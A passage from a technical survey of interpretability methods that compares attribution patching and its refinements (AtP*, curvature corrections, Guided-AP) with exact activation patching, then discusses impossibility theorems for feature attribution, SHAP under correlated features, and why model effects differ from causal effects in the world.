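3. Replace that component's activation with the saved one and let the rest of the network run.
4. Measure how far the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" has moved.

Suppose this difference is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. If patching one head raises it from −3 to −1, that head's activation restores a third of the gap. The two prompts differ only in who gives the bag, so the test doesn't measure anything the model does the same way on both, such as recognising that the next word should be a name.

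The direction of copying matters. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", copying one into the second run restores the answer, but damaging one in the first run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, copying only one doesn't restore the answer, but damaging either one is enough to lose it.

Attribution patching estimates the same effect without rerunning the model for each component:

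$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{second}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here a is the component's activation, m is the difference between the two logits, and backpropagation computes the slope on the second prompt. This is gradient times input from Section 1, with the change in activation replacing the input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component.

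Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each token takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, or about 30,000 times less. Nanda acknowledges that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible search would first patch each head at all tokens together, which takes 1,200 passes. If ten heads turned out to matter, testing those token by token would take another 1,000, for a total of 2,200. Attribution patching would still take about 550 times less computation.

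Nanda describes attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. In GPT-2 Small, its estimates were good for individual heads and most layer outputs but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP, where patching changes much of the information that later layers receive.

### Checking from the top of the list

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) turned screening followed by exact checks into a defined procedure and tested it. They scored every component with attribution patching, sorted the components by the size of the estimate, and then applied activation patching to them in order, starting with the largest.

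Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, illustrates why a gradient screen is necessary. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has about 2.7 billion neuron positions (one neuron at one token), and activation patching needs a forward pass for each. If attribution patching ranks the positions first, checking the top 1,000 takes 1,000 passes plus the few needed for the gradient.

The checks expose false positives, which have little effect when patched, but miss false negatives, which rank too low on the list to be tested. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives.

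The first is saturated attention, which is the saturation problem from Section 2 inside an attention head. The head sets how much to draw on each earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores. Suppose s is 8 on the original prompt and −2 after patching. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.000335, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.0034, about 260 times too small.

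To fix it, Kramár and colleagues calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, they would multiply the true drop of 0.88 by the slope of the output with respect to the attention weight. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

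Their remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the network has 24 layers and the indirect effect in the example passes through just one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other 22 estimates remain 0.1. The combined score is (10 + 0 + 2.2)/23 = 0.53, which moves the component well up the list.

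Cancellation between direct and indirect effects does not explain every miss that GradDrop corrected. Of the three neurons with the largest such misses, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

### Bounding what the screen missed

AtP\*, the combination of the two fixes, can still miss important components. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the components below the top of the list. For each component, they compare the average effect of patching subsets that contain it with the average effect of patching subsets that don't.

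Suppose the averages are 0.50 and 0.42, and the standard error of the difference is 0.02. The component's estimated effect is 0.08, and a one-sided 99% upper limit is 0.08 + 2.33 × 0.02 = 0.127. The highest limit among the unchecked components bounds the largest effect the screen could have missed. Each forward pass provides information about all the components, so this takes much less compute than testing them separately. The calculation assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up, so the bound can be wrong if the components interact strongly.

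Kramár and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion weights. One pair of prompts asked which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, and another resembled the John and Mary sentences. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and check the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer than testing components in random order, in random subsets or in blocks. AtP\* found some important components that the plain gradient had ranked too low, and itself ranked only a small minority too low.

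Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, so its success did not depend on carefully matched prompts. The two fixes are not always worthwhile. Cancellation tends to differ between prompts, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain gradient for neurons in that setting.

The tests covered only a few sets of prompts, because finding out which components truly matter requires testing every one. The largest model tested was also much smaller than Chinchilla, so the share of important components that a screen would miss in a model of Chinchilla's size is unknown.

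Gradients that leave out part of the network make a poor screen. *AtP\** mentions an alternative that takes less compute, the direct effect, which ignores what later layers do with a component's output. *reward-lens* (2026) compared a similar score with activation patching in reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. Across the 64 attention and MLP blocks, none of the six rank correlations was above 0.3, and three were negative. In one case, the last three MLPs had the highest direct scores, while patching had its largest effects in the first two layers. Each correlation came from a single pair of answers, but the pattern makes sense because early layers affect the output mostly through later ones.

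### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients is another way to deal with saturation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes its use in edge attribution patching, a version of attribution patching that scores the connections between components. This variant, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with the average of gradients taken at several points between the two prompts' embeddings. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP-IG to score all components together in a large study, because patching each one separately would take too much compute.

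Another method moves only one component from its old activation to its new one and averages the gradient along that path. With enough steps, completeness guarantees that the score equals the effect of activation patching. McCann (2026) tested this on Pythia-70m in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. Integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects of replacing each of the model's six blocks with its average activation, compared with 0.05 for attribution patching. Attribution patching was also unreliable in five tiny transformers trained to track brackets, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59, three of them negative.

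McCann points out that the near-perfect match for integrated gradients is a mathematical identity rather than a discovery about the model. The method also saves no compute, since McCann used 32 gradients per component, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. EAP-IG takes little compute because it moves the whole input at once, but the guarantee for individual components no longer applies.

McCann attributes the failure of attribution patching to training, which leaves the network near a minimum of its loss, where gradients are small and noisy. That cannot be the whole explanation, because attribution patching worked well on the fully trained Pythia models in the DeepMind study. McCann replaced whole blocks, while Kramár and colleagues replaced single neurons or parts of single heads, and linear estimates are usually worse for larger changes. McCann's correlation is also based on only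 six blocks, which is very few.

### Estimating the error from curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size of the error instead of just the ranking. They apply the Taylor formula from Section 2 to an activation a that changes by δ:

$$\text{true effect} = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder}$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second depends on curvature, through H, the table of second derivatives at the starting activation. Zhang and Wang add this term to the estimate as a correction. They also divide its size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score:

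$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla m\cdot\delta|}$$

A score near 0 means the correction is small compared with the estimate, while a score near 1 means the correction could double or cancel the estimate.

If the output is log(1 + eᵃ), then at a = 0 the slope is 0.5 and the second derivative is 0.25. Raising a from 0 to 1 gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 and a second-order correction of ½ × 0.25 × 1² = 0.125. Raising a from 0 to 8 gives a gradient estimate of 4 and a correction of 8. Zhang and Wang handle large changes by dividing them into equal steps and recalculating both terms at each step.

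| Change in a | True effect | Gradient only | One correction | Corrections in four steps | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.620 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.621 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 8 | 7.31 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 7.47 | 2.00 |

For the small change, one correction removes nearly all the error. For the large change, one correction overshoots so far that the estimate is worse than with no correction, but four steps bring it close to the true value.

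In real networks, most of the error came from how later layers responded to the patched activation. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the network's output, and corrections based on the activation function's curvature made the estimates much worse. Zhang and Wang argue that earlier fixes, including AtP\*, are incomplete because they use only local information. This criticism fits AtP\*'s attention fix better than its GradDrop fix, which changes how the gradient passes through later layers. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works with different components.

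The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task uses sentences like the John and Mary example. In the factual task, the model has to complete a fact, and the contrasting prompt has one token replaced at random.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Corrections in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
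| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Llama's largest improvement was an 82% reduction, from 19.8% to 3.5%. The corrections hardly helped on the factual task. Pythia's result on names shows the same overshooting as the worked case.

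The large errors that remain are hard to explain. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on one head at a time. By completeness, these estimates should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia's name task the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.8% with about 40. Either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimates and the measured effects differ for some reason other than curvature.

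A gradient screen can still work when the gradient misestimates the sizes of effects, because the screen uses only their order. For Gemma-2-2B on facts, the gradient's average error was 52%, but its ranking of the heads had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, the highest correlation that Zhang and Wang report.

They also describe a real false negative in GPT-2. Head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated words, had the seventh-largest effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

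On Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged estimates were also off by more than half.

A flag can be useful even when the correction fails. In Section 2, the estimate from slope and curvature missed almost the whole rise of this same function, log(1 + eᵃ), as a moved from −10 to 0. But R is 5 for that move, so the score correctly flags the gradient as unreliable.

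Computing the reliability score for every head would take more computation than patching every head exactly. The score contains the second-derivative term, which takes at least one extra backward pass per head, and a backward pass takes about as much computation as two exact patches. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation, but those figures are relative to correcting every head, not to measuring every head exactly. Their analysis is therefore probably more useful for understanding why gradients fail than for saving computation.

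### Guided-AP: learning from a few exact measurements

A few months later, the same two researchers and a third colleague tried a different approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). They noticed that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, measures a small sample of components exactly, finds the median error and adds it to every unchecked estimate. It then uses its remaining exact measurements to check the largest estimates.

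For example, suppose the true effects of five sampled neurons exceed their estimates by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. The median is 0.03, so an unmeasured neuron with an estimate of 0.10 gets a corrected estimate of 0.13. The mean would have added 0.124 because of one unusual neuron.

The table shows how much Guided-AP lowered the average error with 256 exact measurements per layer, compared with using the same running time only to check the largest estimates. The agreement task tests whether the model matches a verb to its subject.

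| Model | Names | Facts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

In Qwen3-32B, the 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. The sample has to be representative, so Guided-AP draws equally from neurons with large and small estimates. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the error on Gemma nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

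The correction improves estimates of effect sizes more than it helps find the most important neurons. On Gemma, both methods already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. Adding the same number to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron also leaves the order of those estimates unchanged, unless they are ranked by absolute value. The correction is therefore of little use for making a shortlist, but more useful for measuring how much of an effect comes from thousands of small contributions.

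Checking the largest estimates is also sometimes faster than Guided-AP. On Gemma's agreement task, it needed only 32 checks to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect, and took about a third as long. On the name task, it took almost eight times as long to reach the same level.

Guided-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct the component's estimated average effect on new prompts, without exact measurements on the new ones. For attention heads on the factual task, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. Estimating the typical errors takes computation, so the method is worthwhile only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts. For studies with fewer prompts, checking more components directly is better.

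The learned correction can also make the estimates worse. On the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error of the averages by 52%. The measurements came mainly from prompts where a head's estimate was large, and the estimate's error on those prompts may not have been typical of the others.

### Agreement can depend on the model

Two robot-control models provide a test outside ordinary language tasks. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the instruction. They then patched the attention output of whole layers in the part of each model that generates movements.

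| Model | Correlation of effect sizes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Attribution patching was an excellent substitute for activation patching in GR00T but almost useless in π0.5. Their results differed most for swapped directions, where attribution patching predicted effects near zero or slightly positive in several layers, while activation patching found clearly negative ones. Leaving out swapped directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25, so they were not the only problem.

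Large components tend to make linear estimates less accurate, but Wulff and Cangelosi patched whole layers in both models, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The two models also combine language with movement differently, and two models are too few to isolate the cause. Wulff and Cangelosi used the attribution results to choose which layers to check exactly, so their study cannot show how many important layers the gradient missed.

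The screen was hardly necessary here because the movement-generating part of GR00T has only 32 layers. Patching every layer takes 32 forward passes per example, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four. For a model where it isn't known how well the two methods agree, patching all the layers on a few hundred examples would be a reasonable first step.

### From a ranking to a tested hypothesis

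Researchers can also screen in one system and confirm in another. Im and colleagues did this with the module from Section 2, which edits a model's activations to imitate or undo the effect of a user blaming a story's author. They used integrated gradients to find the most important edits.

Unexpectedly, many of the highest scores belonged to spaces, line breaks and punctuation, and others to the question "Is the author in the wrong?". In Gemma, 29.5% of one kind of indentation token had scores in the top 5%. Im and colleagues therefore proposed that the original model carries the user's suggestion in its activations at these tokens.

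To test this, they removed the module and used activation patching on the original model, copying activations at the chosen tokens between runs with and without the suggestion. This reproduced 16.2% of the suggestion's effect on next-token probabilities in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across the groups of tokens tested, patching the chosen tokens had 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of patching the same number of random tokens. The results were consistent with the hypothesis but left more than 80% of the suggestion's influence unexplained.

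Testing on the original model mattered because learned interventions can have exaggerated effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines methods that learn which part of an activation to copy between prompts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the learned part of the final activation changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as copying the whole activation.

This is possible because the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and the learned part has an effect of 3, the remaining part must have an effect of about −2. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the method to match the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing any learned intervention with copying the whole activation, which requires no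 training.

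## What can gradients and perturbations both miss?

Even if an experimenter exactly measures the effect of removing part of an input, and a gradient agrees with the measurement, the result can still be the wrong answer to the question that prompted the experiment. That question may have been about a different change to the input, or about patients and borrowers rather than the model that scores them.

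### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some popular attribution scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting how a model behaves. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete, as defined in Section 1, if its scores add up to the change in output from the reference to the real input. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, the scores for that model are the sums of the scores for the other two.

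The task is to infer from the scores how a model's output would change if the input changed, for instance whether the output would rise if one feature increased slightly. The theorems also apply to identifying features a model should ignore, and to recourse, which means telling someone what to change to get a different decision.

The problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 3x − 2x², with the input at 1 and the reference at 0. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 in both cases. But raising x to 1.1 raises f₁ to 1.1 and lowers f₂ to 3.3 − 2.42 = 0.88. Someone who sees only the score can't tell the two functions apart. If they predict a rise with probability p, they are right about f₁ with probability p and about f₂ with probability 1 − p. Their average accuracy is therefore 1/2 for any p, the same as tossing a coin.

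The argument also applies to models with many features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that if a model uses only one feature, a complete method that gives unused features zero must give that feature the whole change in output between the reference and the input. If the method is also linear, this fixes the scores for any sum of such one-feature models. We can bend each one-feature function near the input without changing its values at the input and the reference. The scores then stay the same, but the response to a small change reverses.

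This worst-case result shows that models with the same scores, including neural networks, can behave in opposite ways. It does not show how often trained networks behave like f₂, so integrated gradients could still be a good guide to a particular network. Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both.

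The plain gradient distinguishes the two functions, because the slope at x = 1 is 1 for f₁ and 3 − 4 = −1 for f₂. The gradient isn't a complete attribution method, so the main theorem doesn't cover it, and Bilodeau and colleagues treat it separately. However, the slope is reliable only for small enough changes, as a third function shows.

| Function | Integrated gradients, SHAP or removal | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
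|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| x − 30x(x − 1)² | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

The third function has the same score and the same slope as the first. Its output rises slightly at x = 1.01, as the slope predicts, but is well below 1 at x = 1.1. Setting x to zero lowers all three outputs by 1, so a removal test doesn't separate them either, but running each model at x = 1.1 does.

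Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then running the model repeatedly on the changes that matter. They find that this direct approach can outperform more complex attribution methods. Testing a claim about a whole range of inputs takes many more runs than testing a single specified change.

Rarer exceptions take more tests to find. If raising x lowers the output for 1% of the inputs in a range, an experimenter needs to test 299 random inputs from that range for a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. If it does so for only 0.1%, the experimenter needs 2,995. A report that "raising x increased the output in all 299 tests" should therefore state the range of inputs, because the tests don't cover inputs outside that range and can miss rare exceptions inside it.

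### Responses from 2025 and 2026

One response is to use a method that the theorems don't cover. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of a language model's internal components. The training keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the others with values from a contrasting prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the model still gives its original answer. It varies the number of components kept, so the ranking has to work for both short and long lists.

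They give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply. The first is that only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing, and the scores need not add up to any particular total. This is correct but not very reassuring, because the theorem doesn't cover plain gradients either, and they still fail on the third function above. The second reason is much better. The user chooses what the ranking should achieve, and training optimises that directly, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues asked for. The ranking is then useful for that goal but may be a poor guide to other questions, such as what would happen if someone slightly increased one component's activation.

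Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if a model has little curvature, and a method satisfies the usual axioms and changes its scores only slightly when the model changes slightly, then its scores are nearly the same as gradient times input (measured from the reference). So they keep linearity and drop completeness. Their method divides the input space into small boxes, defines the scores for a model that is 1 inside a box and 0 elsewhere, and adds up the boxes to approximate the real model. In their introductory version, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. With only one feature, the score is just the output, which is 1 for both f₁ and f₂, so dropping completeness does not by itself solve the problem.

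In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the functions in some class that match the model's output at one input, then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set. They measure a set's complexity, roughly, by how well its functions can fit random labels.

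By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, but it becomes informative if we also know that the model's slopes and curvature are small. Likewise, SHAP values are uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree, but they become informative if we also know that the tree is shallow. As an example for gradients, suppose the slope at x = 1 is 1 and we know that the second derivative is always between −2 and 2. By the Taylor formula in Section 2, raising x by 0.1 then raises the output by 0.1, give or take at most ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01. This range for the second derivative excludes the third function in the table, whose second derivative is −60 at x = 1.

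These results matter most to people who receive an explanation but cannot run the model, such as a rejected loan applicant. A researcher who can run it has much more information than the definition allows for. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how smooth or simple their models are, or confirm that an explanation holds throughout a stated neighbourhood of the input. The recipient would still need a way to check these statements, because people can build models whose explanations mislead.

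### When two inputs always change together

How the question is defined also matters when inputs are correlated. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) analyse a version of the example in Section 2, where the model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ but the two are always equal. Both features are 0 in half the data and 1 in the other half. To explain the output at (1, 1), SHAP can draw values for unknown features either independently of the known ones or conditional on them.

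| Known features | Expected output, independent replacement | Expected output, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting scores for x₁ and x₂ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |

The difference comes from the third row, where conditional replacement sets x₁ to 1 because x₂ = 1, so x₂ gets half the credit.

Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement is right because the goal is to explain the software. Its inputs cause its output, and an experimenter can set one input without changing the others, even if the corresponding properties always go together in the world. Their experiments add little to this argument because they used linear models and defined the correct score as a feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly what independent replacement calculates.

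Independent replacement can create impossible inputs such as (1, 0), and a trained model may behave strangely on them, as in the removal tests of Section 4. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that independent replacement is true to the model, conditional replacement is true to the data, and neither is right in general.

Their first example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score, then set the top ten to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by the independent-replacement score. This was guaranteed because, in a linear model, that score is the exact change from setting a feature to its average. Still, the independent-replacement score is the right one if the applicant wants to know which entries on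 the form determined the bank's decision.

In the second example, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had left out. Independent replacement worked about as well with a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

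Spreading credit makes sense in the gene example, which is a case of screening, but it produces false positives when the goal is to confirm what a particular model uses. Conditional scores can also reveal indirect influence. For example, if a lender removes a protected characteristic from its model, conditional replacement can still give that characteristic credit when other features carry the same information.

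*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses knowledge of why the features are correlated. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ also changes x₁, and x₂ gets half the credit in the example above. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, x₁ gets all the credit. This method suits an applicant considering paying off a debt, because doing so may change several entries on the form. However, it requires a causal diagram, which users often don't have.

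### What a zero score leaves open

Correlation can also produce false negatives, even across a whole dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model whose output clearly varies with a feature, even though that feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible input in the data. This can happen because SHAP with independent replacement also runs the model on feature combinations that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can cancel the feature's real effect.

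To see how the cancellation works, let f = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂, with the same data as before, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | No |

Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is 1. At both inputs in the data, SHAP averages these two effects and gives x₁ a score of zero.

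Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that it is safe to discard features with small average scores if the user shuffles each column of the data separately before computing the scores. Shuffling adds combinations such as (1, 0) to the dataset, so x₁ in the example gets nonzero scores. However, a feature may now look important only because of combinations that never occur in practice.

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find that Shapley values and LIME can fail to detect locally important features even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact.

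Retraining the model creates another difficulty. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, carry almost the same information, and training's random starting point determines which one the model relies on more. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then put x₁ first for some models and x₂ first for others, so it can't also be stable, meaning that it keeps the same order after retraining. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can be both faithful and stable unless it allows ties. (They call a ranking without ties "complete", which is unrelated to completeness in Section 1.) In their survey of 77 public datasets, retraining changed the order of some features in 68%.

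They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties. This is sensible for finding out which features are useful for a prediction task. But an applicant rejected by one particular model needs an explanation of that model, and averaging it with 24 others could hide which features it used. If the bank retrains its model and the feature ranking changes, both rankings may be correct, each for the model it describes.

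### Effects on a model and effects in the world

None of these methods can show from the model alone that a feature causes the outcome the model predicts. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Greater age raised the predicted risk, but higher blood pressure and a larger waist lowered it.

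The gradient and a perturbation would agree exactly here. Because the model is linear, raising the blood pressure entry by 20 points would lower the risk score by the same amount for every person in the survey. A dataset-wide edit like those in Section 6 would confirm the effect, and no side effect of the edit could be responsible, since the edit changes only that entry.

It would still be dangerous to conclude that raising patients' blood pressure helps them live longer. Serious illness can lower both blood pressure and weight, so low values may partly be signs that someone is already ill. The model can use these signs to make better predictions whether or not they cause death. Changing the number in the software also leaves the patient's illness, age and medication unchanged, while a real treatment might alter some of them.

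Janzing and colleagues mark this distinction with separate symbols for a property of a person and the number the algorithm receives for it. Setting the number shows how it affects the algorithm's output. To learn what happens when a doctor changes the property itself, researchers need a randomised trial, or observational data with defensible assumptions about what else affects both blood pressure and survival.

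The same caution applies to the gene experiment. The 40 genes caused the simulated response only because Chen and colleagues wrote the simulation that way. In real patients, a high-scoring gene could simply be correlated with one that affects the response. To find out, a laboratory would have to alter the gene's activity in cells and measure their response to the drug.
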